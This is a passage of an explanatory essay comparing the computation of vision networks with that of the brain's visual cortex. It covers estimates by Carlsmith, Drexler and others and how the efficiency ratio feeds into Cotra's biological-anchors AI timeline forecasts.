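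Carlsmith describes his values for f and k as very made-up and trusts the results even less than his estimates from neurons and synapses. He takes them only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't far too low. Getting well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of that range, requires assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about 0.1 percent of the FLOPs of a model that would cover about 1 percent of V1, and he finds it at least interesting that the assumption has to be so extreme.

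### An estimate from CoAtNet-7

The LessWrong post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* pairs a much larger network with a smaller region. Its author matched CoAtNet-7, the most accurate classifier in the earlier cost table, with the whole of V1, which amounts to setting both f and k to 1. The post puts V1 at 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so at ten pictures per second the whole brain comes to

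(86 × 10⁹ ÷ 280 × 10⁶) × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Counting multiplications and additions separately doubles this to 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Using the better estimate of 1.3 billion neurons for V1 then lowers it to about 3 × 10¹⁵.

The author chose V1 alone to be conservative and to leave out processing that current algorithms don't cover. But V1 neurons mostly detect edges, while a classifier also names the object, which in the brain depends on later areas. Comparing the whole network with V1 alone therefore makes the network look inefficient. The network's early layers would be a fairer match for V1.

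The post also compares power, which has the advantage of needing no value for B. Its estimates are 13 watts for CoAtNet-7, at ten pictures per second on hardware that performs 2 × 10¹² FLOPs per joule, and 0.18 watts for V1, about 1 percent of the brain's 20. The result depends heavily on the network. With the corrected FLOP count, CoAtNet-7 would draw 26 watts, about 140 times as much as V1. EfficientNet-B2 would draw 0.01 watts on the same hardware, an eighteenth of V1's power, though real chips run networks of that type less efficiently than their FLOP counts suggest.

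After collecting most of the data, the author came to doubt the estimate, because V1 and its neighbours do much more than recognise still pictures 512 pixels wide. The eye has 120 million rods, the cells that detect dim light, while the picture has about a quarter of a million pixels. The brain also combines blurred fragments from successive eye movements into one scene, builds something like a three-dimensional model, and works out what is happening as the scene changes. The author wrote that no algorithm came close to people at these tasks, so the assumption that a network already did the work of one brain region was not justified. An attempt to make the same estimate for hearing had a similar problem, because speech recognition had not yet matched people in noisy rooms.

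### Drexler's task fractions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler asked whether a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could exceed the brain's basic capacity. Such a machine cost about $150,000 in 2017. Drexler wanted to avoid equating a spike at a synapse with some number of FLOPs, so he compared fractions. For each task he estimated two:

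- the share of the machine's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that a network needs to do the task at human speed
- the share of the brain's current activity that a neural system would need for an equivalent task

Dividing the brain's share by the machine's share gives the machine's capacity as a multiple of the brain's.

For vision, he used Google's Inception design, which sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. He estimated that it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten pictures per second, or 10⁻⁵ of the capacity of a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine. The visual cortex makes up more than 10 percent of the brain, and he assumed that extracting the same features would take about 1 percent of it, or 10⁻³ of the brain. On these figures, the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity, which makes the brain equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s. GoogLeNet, the 2014 network built on this design, needs 3 × 10⁹ FLOPs per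 picture when additions are counted separately from multiplications, which lowers the ratio to about 33.

Drexler admitted that nobody can say exactly how much of the brain's activity corresponds to the network's, since feedback and attention affect even the earliest visual areas. But he thought it would be hard to argue for a share above 0.1 or below 0.001 for early visual processing. His example uses 0.001, while a share of 0.1 would give a multiple of 10,000.

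He got multiples of 1,000 from speech recognition, 100 from translation and about 10 from Moravec's retina estimate, and concluded that the machine probably equals or exceeds the brain. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the brain's share for each task himself. He also made no allowance for networks that match people on a benchmark but do worse elsewhere. Carlsmith's middle k of 100 would by itself reduce the vision multiple to 1.

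### Why these estimates can't measure R

All these calculations have the same form. If F stands for the estimate of the whole brain's FLOP/s that a network gives, then F = (N × r × k) / (s × f), and the efficiency ratio is

R = B / F

The table uses each writer's own inputs:

| Network and region | Network's FLOP/s | Share of the brain | F | R if B is 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2, low estimate | 10¹¹ | 0.1–1% | 10¹³–10¹⁴ | 10–100 |
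| EfficientNet-B2, middle estimate | 10¹² | 0.01–0.1% | 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ | 0.1–1 |
| EfficientNet-B2, high estimate | 10¹³ | 0.003–0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.003–0.03 |
| CoAtNet-7, all of V1 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 0.3% | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1 |
| Inception, 1% of the visual cortex | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ | 100 |

Using F as the value of B always returns an R of 1, whatever the inputs.

Drexler's multiple of 100 for Inception can be interpreted in two ways. It equals R when B is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because that is the capacity of his machine. Drexler concludes that the brain has a hundredth of the machine's capacity. Someone convinced by the neuron counts that B is 10¹⁵ would instead conclude that Inception uses a hundredth of the computation the brain uses for the same work. The comparison of Inception with the visual cortex gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

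Carlsmith's conclusion about his mechanistic range has the same weakness. It relies on F as evidence about B, which makes sense only if networks and the cortex are about equally efficient. If networks were a thousand times more efficient, F would be a thousand times lower than the FLOP/s needed to imitate the brain's own workings.

R also depends on how B is defined. Carlsmith discusses several meanings of the brain's FLOP/s, including the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems with the brain's abilities will use, which he considers the most relevant to forecasting AI. If B is defined this way, F is a reasonable guide to it, but R is 1 by definition because both measure what engineers need. R is informative only when B is the FLOP/s needed to run a model that works roughly as the brain does, such as one with a unit for every neuron and synapse. The mechanistic method estimates this number.

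### How the choices change R

The next table takes B from the mechanistic method and uses 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for N × r, as Carlsmith does. Rows two to four each change one choice from the row above, and the last row uses his most demanding values. The results are calculated from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured f.

| Choices | R if B is 10¹³ | R if B is 10¹⁵ | R if B is 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the visual cortex, s = 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
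| Smaller visual cortex, s = 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Also f = 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Also k = 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| V1 only, s = 0.003, with f = 0.01 and k = 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

With B at 10¹⁵, the choices of s, f and k move R from 10,000 to 0.003, a factor of about three million. A network needs a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation in the top row and over 300 times the brain's computation in the bottom row. Carlsmith's range for B can raise or lower R in every row by up to another factor of 100.

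For a model with a unit for every neuron and synapse, Carlsmith put the probability that the minimum lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at only about 60 percent, with about 15 percent on lower values and 25 percent on higher ones. He also thinks it very plausible that modelling every neuron is more than necessary, in which case a smaller budget would be enough and R would be lower.

Physics sets a looser limit on how high B could go. Erasing a bit releases at least a certain amount of heat (Landauer's principle), and ordinary computers erase bits with every FLOP. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer that erases bits this way could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In theory a machine can compute while erasing very few bits, so this isn't a strict limit on B. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that matching the brain's abilities takes far fewer FLOP/s than the number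 of bits the brain erases each second. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 percent.

The computation done by the visual areas alone might be easier to estimate than that of the whole brain. The vision scientist Kate Storrs told Open Philanthropy that it seems possible to estimate the computation needed for V1's essential functions to within a couple of orders of magnitude. Such an estimate would replace B × s in the formula, removing the need to choose whether to apportion the brain's computation by neurons, synapses or volume. She added that V1 specialists might still emphasise unexplained activity, and that 20 to 30 percent of V1 neurons don't seem to respond to visual input.

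Other choices matter less. Measuring s as a share of the cortex's neurons instead of the brain's raises R about fivefold. Using four pictures per second instead of ten raises R by a factor of 2.5, and counting EfficientNet-B2's multiplications and additions separately halves it.

### Detection and newer networks

The choice of network and task has a larger effect. The table keeps ten pictures per second, B at 10¹⁵, s at 0.1 and k at 1, and counts two FLOPs per MAC:

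| Network | Task | FLOP/s | R if f = 1 | R if f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 (2019) | classification | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5,000 | 50 |
| Smallest EfficientDet (2019) | detection | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 2,000 | 20 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S+ (2025) | general features | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 830 | 8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-H+ (2025) | general features | 3.4 × 10¹² | 29 | 0.3 |
| EfficientDet-D7 (2019) | detection | 6.5 × 10¹² | 15 | 0.15 |
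| CoAtNet-7 (2021) | classification | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 2 | 0.02 |

Replacing EfficientNet-B2 with EfficientDet-D7 lowers R by a factor of about 300. Carlsmith notes that using such a network as the baseline could add a few orders of magnitude to his estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. But detection covers more of what the visual cortex does, because the network has to locate every object in the picture. If the change of task raised the share f from 1 to 10 percent, R would fall by a factor of only about 30.

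Much of the drop also comes from D7's very large input images. The smallest EfficientDet needs only 2.5 times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B2, though it is much less accurate than D7. Without human scores for detecting objects at a glance, there is no good way to choose between the two detectors.

With ViT-H+, the ratio is 170 times lower than with EfficientNet-B2. Applying a k of 100 as well would be a mistake, because k measures how much EfficientNet-B2 would have to grow, and ViT-H+ is already much larger. The features of ViT-H+ also serve tasks other than classification, so a larger f is appropriate. With f at 10 percent, R is about 3. A newer network therefore doesn't necessarily raise R.

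One can also avoid guessing f and ask what value would make R equal to 1:

f = (N × r × k) / (B × s)

The tests on people support a k of about 10 for naming objects and, for pictures shown for 200 milliseconds, a rate of five per second. EfficientNet-B2 scaled up tenfold would then need 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If the visual cortex has 5 percent of the brain's neurons and B is 10¹⁵, the visual cortex's computing capacity is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. R is then above 1 as long as f, the share of the visual cortex's work that goes to naming objects, is more than 0.2 percent. At Carlsmith's middle guess of 1 percent for f, R is 5. With B at 10¹³ the threshold for f rises to 20 percent, and with B at 10¹⁷ it falls to 0.002 percent.

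### The wheelbarrow objection

Finding a threshold for f helps only if f has a value. Carlsmith says his biggest hesitation about these estimates is that it may not have one, and he illustrates this with a question adapted from Nick Beckstead: "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow and a horse can both move a load, but no part of the horse's legs does the wheelbarrow's job while the rest does something else. Carlsmith doubts that it makes sense to say even that the fraction is at least a millionth, because there may be no such fraction, not because it may be smaller.

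If f has no value, Drexler's bounds of 0.001 and 0.1 have the same problem as a single guess. Widening the range would help only if f had a value that was hard to measure, because a wide enough range would then be sure to contain it.

One way to define f is to ask how many neurons evolution would save if it rebuilt the visual cortex without the ability to name objects. Carlsmith mentions this approach and notes that such questions are hard to answer. The saving could be close to zero, because other visual tasks use many of the same results as naming does.

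Carlsmith's best reply is that brains evolved to see, but not to multiply or play board games. Kording told Open Philanthropy that people used to consider multiplying large numbers and playing chess strong signs of intelligence, and that machines with the right hardware now do both fairly easily. Animals, by contrast, have needed to spot predators and food for hundreds of millions of years.

This is a good reason to compare networks with brains on vision instead of arithmetic, but it doesn't give f a value. Brains also didn't evolve to be efficient at telling apart 120 breeds of dog, as ImageNet requires. And a piece of cortex may have spare computing capacity even for a task it evolved to do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas September 17 2019* (2019), Jonas, another of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, considered it possible that a chunk of cortex has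 several orders of magnitude more capacity than its task requires. If so, a high R would only reflect this spare capacity.

The similarities between networks and visual neurons are a better answer to the wheelbarrow question. Classifiers and the visual cortex both contain edge detectors, whereas a wheelbarrow has nothing in common with a leg. Carlsmith cites researchers who found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision network they examined closely, and V4 neurons also respond to curves. For edges and curves, it makes sense to ask how much of the cortex does what the network does. The overlap shrinks at later stages, so Drexler stated his bounds only for early visual processing. But networks that never learned to name objects develop similar early features, so the overlap is evidence of shared early vision more than of how much of the cortex names objects.

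The value of f matters less for a more general network, because the network does more of what the region does, which brings f closer to 1. If ViT-H+ did everything the visual cortex does, and the visual cortex had 5 percent of the brain's neurons, R would be about 15 with B at 10¹⁵. But ViT-H+ processes still pictures and can't track a ball or guide a hand. A network that also did those jobs would probably need more FLOPs, which would lower R. Engineers could find out by how much by building such a network and counting its operations, without having to divide up the cortex by task.

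## What forecasters have drawn from the comparison

A forecaster needs a value of R to convert a brain's FLOP/s into the FLOP/s of a future AI system, but nobody can measure R well. Forecasts in the 1990s mostly left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. They predicted human-level AI once a computer with the brain's FLOP/s cost $1,000 or $10,000, usually between 2010 and 2030. Forecasters have also used estimates from vision directly. *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* uses the CoAtNet-7 figure for predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus, but warns that the figure gives no sharp bounds. R matters most visibly in Cotra's 2020 report, which explicitly adjusts for how efficient networks are compared with brains.

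### Where the ratio enters

Cotra estimates the FLOPs needed to train a transformative model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the formula

training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Stands for | Cotra's value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOPs the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second | about 10¹⁶ |
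| P | number of parameters, or weights | about 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| H | horizon, the subjective seconds of behaviour that make up one data point | from one second to several years |
| K, α | how the number of data points needed grows with P | taken from theory and earlier networks |

R affects the training estimate through F, the number of FLOPs a model performs per subjective second. F is ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, which implies an R of 0.1. F also determines the number of parameters, P, because she assumes that a model has about one parameter for every 30 of these FLOPs. If α is 1, so that data needs grow in proportion to parameters, lowering R by a factor of 10 raises the training estimate by a factor of 100.

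Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists weights of 65 percent for the three anchors that scale up neural networks and 10 percent for the genome anchor, so the four anchors that use F make up three-quarters of the forecast. The other two, the lifetime and evolution anchors, count training compute without using the size of the model.

Cotra broke the factor of ten into two parts when she spoke to Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She said that things people design tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than things that evolved, which would put F at about 100 times the brain's figure. She then took off one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a person does. For equal work, then, the R she had in mind was closer to 0.01 than to 0.1.

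In her examples, eyes have more megapixels than cameras, are smaller and take less energy to make, while solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. She acknowledged that the answer depends on the metric, and none of these metrics is arithmetic per task. The tests on people and the neuron counts point to a higher R for naming objects. With a B of 10¹⁵ and EfficientNet-B2 scaled up tenfold, R falls to 0.01 only if naming objects takes up as little as 0.002 percent of the visual cortex's work.

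### How much weight Cotra gave to vision

Vision served as a check in the argument for F. According to Eleni Shor, who later tested the claim, Cotra wrote that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a similar example. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, uses about as much compute as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra thought the two were about equally impressive, though Alexander asked what a bee was supposed to be impressive at.

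From what she called a cursory examination, Cotra concluded that her estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model was fairly unlikely to be wrong by several orders of magnitude. If training took ten orders of magnitude more compute than she estimated, she reasoned, the models of 2020 should have fallen far short of even a fruit fly, whose brain is a hundredth the size of a bee's. If it took ten orders of magnitude less, those models should have matched primates or large birds. Such a coarse check can reveal an R that is wrong by a factor of a billion, but it can't distinguish an R of 0.1 from an R of 10.

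Cotra also had a reason to give image networks little weight. In typical designs, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOPs per forward pass. The networks above that range are usually pure image models, such as EfficientNet-B2 at about 220 FLOPs per parameter. She considered them less representative of a transformative model than networks that handle language or learn by trial and error. When she released the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described its specific numbers as very much in flux.

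### Bees and a small network

Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern who posted as guicost, examined the bee claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021). Shor used few-shot image classification, in which a classifier sees only a few labelled examples of each category before sorting new pictures. Learning a new task from a few examples seems relevant to a transformative model, but Shor chose this task mainly because researchers had tested both bees and networks on it.

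The bee data came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A honeybee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, flew into the next chamber and chose among four pictures, one of which led to sugar solution. During three days of training, the correct picture was an exact copy of the sample. In the hardest test, the bees had to choose a different picture from the same category: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. They were right about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. They did no better with exact copies, probably because they saw each picture at only around 20 by 20 pixels from where they made their choice.

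Shor used a 2019 network design by Lee and colleagues, a 12-layer relative of the ResNets. It sorted 32 by 32 pixel pictures into five categories after seeing one example of each, with 72.8 percent accuracy. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 percent with five choices. Even the least accurate network on the public leaderboard beat that estimate, though the bees' pictures may have been harder.

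Shor then estimated the compute on each side:

| | Honeybee | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁶ neurons, 10⁹ synapses | ResNet-18 at 112 × 112 pixels, 5 × 10⁸ FLOPs |
| Adjustment | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the brain; a third of it for the mushroom bodies, which handle vision and learning | scaled down for 12 layers and 32 × 32 pixels |
| Time | about 5 seconds per choice | one forward pass |
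| FLOPs per choice | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |

The figure for the bee's brain uses the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for human synapses and neurons. The five-second figure is close to a guess, because the paper implies only that each visit took less than about 30 seconds.

By these numbers, the bee uses 1,000 times as much compute as the network. Shor still considered the two roughly comparable, because the brain estimate alone could be off by a factor of 100. He concluded that the result broadly supports Cotra's approach.

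The table's figure for the network is too low. Shor scaled it from a similar network, ResNet-18, and noted that working from the published design would be more accurate. Lee and colleagues' network has four blocks of three convolutions with 3 by 3 filters. The blocks have 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels, and the grid starts at 32 by 32 and halves after each block. This design takes about 5 × 10⁸ MACs, or 10⁹ FLOPs, which is 50 times Shor's figure. ResNet-18 is a poor guide because it has fewer channels in most layers and shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width before most of its computation. With this correction, the bee uses about 20 times as much computation as the network. The bee also looks at five pictures on each visit, the sample and four choices. If the network had to process all five, the bee would use only about four times as much, a difference well within the uncertainty.

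Several things bias the comparison against the bee. Its brain also detects motion, judges distance and steers flight, but Shor counted the whole of the mushroom bodies toward the task. The bees had learned only to match copies of pictures and then generalised to categories, while engineers had optimised the network for few-shot classification. Bees also learn from far fewer examples. Other factors could favour the bee. Evolution may have prepared bees to recognise flowers, and some of their learning may have happened during the tests, because the experimenters kept rewarding correct choices.

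Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that a bee may sometimes fly to the wrong picture because it wants to do something else. He divided Shor's factor of 1,000 by about 50, which left about 20, and guessed that a transformative model would need a twentieth of the brain's compute.

Shor also put the result into Cotra's model. If networks need a thousandth of the compute, Carlsmith's range for the brain becomes 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a transformative model, and the median date moves from around 2050 to around 2035. Shor advised moving it only to about 2045. The middle of the new range is 10,000 times lower than Cotra's F, and because F counts twice in the training estimate, that estimate falls by a factor of about 10⁸. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute, the amount available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, grows about 3.6-fold a year,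 so growing by a factor of 10⁸ takes 14 years.

### Cannell's ranking

Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, drew a stronger conclusion in 2022. He argued that total training compute predicts ability about equally well in brains and artificial networks, and that vision networks perform about as well as expected from their compute. For an animal, training compute is the computation its brain does over the time it spends learning. His first examples were eight brains or parts of brains, from a roundworm's to a human's, and nine networks, from an early one that read handwritten digits to GPT-3.

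Cannell assumed that image classification uses about 10 percent of the brain's vision neurons. He ranked a version of CLIP between the visual cortex of the owl monkey, a small nocturnal primate, and that of a human. If he is right, counting only the relevant neurons gives an R near 1, and forecasters can use brain compute with little adjustment.

The 10 percent is a guess at f. It is at the top of the range that Carlsmith tried and is no better supported than his guesses. The ranking is also a loose test. A human brain is many times the size of an owl monkey's, so a network could use compute several times more or less efficiently than a brain and still fall between the two.

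Some readers also doubted that the networks of the time were as impressive as a raven or a bee. Cannell replied that vision is a well-understood case. Networks had predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) since about 2016, and he thinks that brains and networks end up with similar circuits when they learn from similar data. Recordings from IT support this only in part, since networks stopped getting better at predicting IT activity at about half of the explainable variance. Cannell accepted that a gap in algorithms remained between networks and brains, though he thought it was closing.

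Cannell's measure also differs from R in that it compares the computation needed to produce a system rather than the computation needed to run a finished one. This matters for forecasts because a system that takes little computation to run can take a lot to produce. DINOv3's smaller models, for example, take little arithmetic to run but exist only because engineers first trained a much larger one.

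### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that a brain and a computer use their resources in such different ways that matching one quantity between them is useless for forecasting. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to match FLOP/s, because the computation an AI system needs depends on its algorithm, and nobody knew which algorithm would work.

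Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the computation needed for training. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, laboratory research and evolution design things so differently that the computation used by one can't serve as an estimate for the other. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to make the calculation irrelevant, probably by bringing AI sooner. He also thought Moravec was wrong to ignore training, which Cotra later included.

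If he is right, even an exact R for vision would be of little use. It would describe one task and the networks of one period, while forecasters need the ratio for abilities that no network yet has.

In the part of his essay written as a dialogue, Yudkowsky has an imagined Open Philanthropy reply that Cotra's model already includes a term for algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report was a tool for informing views about timelines and was not presented as a complete forecast. This is a fair description of the report, but it doesn't settle how much the report should change anyone's views.

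Vision offers a more direct answer. If brains and networks used computation in unrelated ways, the gap between them on vision could be any size. For adding two numbers, Shor estimates that a person uses a few quadrillion times as much compute as a desktop computer. For seeing, most reasonable choices put R within about three orders of magnitude of 1, and the corrected bee comparison gives a factor of 4 to 20. This is some evidence that brains and networks use computation in similar ways, at least for a task that animals evolved to do. The evidence is weak because the choices of B and f are loose enough to move R by more than that, and because planning or research may be closer to arithmetic than to seeing.

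Events since 2020 have partly supported both Cotra and Yudkowsky. A 2026 Astral Codex Ten post concluded that the scaling laws had mostly held and that the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted had not occurred. Progress had come largely from more compute, as Cotra expected. But Yudkowsky now looks closer to right about the date. He had argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so AI would come earlier than her median either way.

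### A rate of progress taken from AlexNet

Cotra used vision a second time, and relied on it much more, to predict how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability will fall. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six leading ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2019, stopped each one when it reached AlexNet's 2012 accuracy, and counted the FLOPs used up to that point. EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. The training compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same decade, the compute needed to run a classifier of fixed accuracy halved at a similar rate, every 10 to 17 months.

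Cotra then assumed slower progress, with a halving time of two to three years. She argued that large groups of researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model, and that some readers might reasonably adjust towards faster progress instead.

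Those readers would have been closer. Astral Codex Ten compares her assumptions with figures that the analyst John Crox took from Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend on AI and how fast the price of compute would fall. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured rate was about 200 percent:

| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Time to halve the compute | Gain over ten years |
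|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3 times | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| AlexNet-level accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months | about 220 times |
| Frontier AI, 2020–2025 | 3 times | 8 months | 59,000 times |

The last column extends each rate over a decade. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the gap between Cotra's rate and the measured one comes from her decision to assume a slower rate than the vision trend. The other two-thirds is the gap between the vision trend itself and the measured rate, so a forecaster who had used Hernandez and Brown's figure unchanged would still have predicted a rate that was far too slow.

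In 2023 Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, updated the model to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. He and Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

In 2022 Alexander had already tested Cotra's model by changing several of its settings at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He used Hernandez and Brown's faster rate of algorithmic progress, but he also assumed lower spending and a slower fall in the price of compute, which pushed the date the other way. The test therefore hid how much the forecast depended on algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist singled out the figure for algorithmic progress at the time, noting that it rested on one paper about ImageNet classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn,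 of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also guessed that progress would be faster, and objected that Cotra had used single values for such rates instead of ranges.

Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, because researchers have already found most of the savings on easy tasks. Cotra had instead reasoned that progress should be fastest on the narrow benchmark.

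Image classifiers show some of the same pattern. The computation needed to run one fell faster at 87.5 percent accuracy than at 70 to 79 percent, though the faster rate is based on only one pair of networks. Progress at that accuracy then slowed when researchers moved on to other goals. A benchmark can therefore understate progress if it is too easy at the start or if researchers later lose interest in it.

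Over ten years, Cotra's rate and the measured rate in the table give amounts of training compute that differ by a factor of about 4,000. Because F counts twice, an error in R of a factor of about 65 would change the forecast by as much, and reasonable choices about vision can change R by far more than that.
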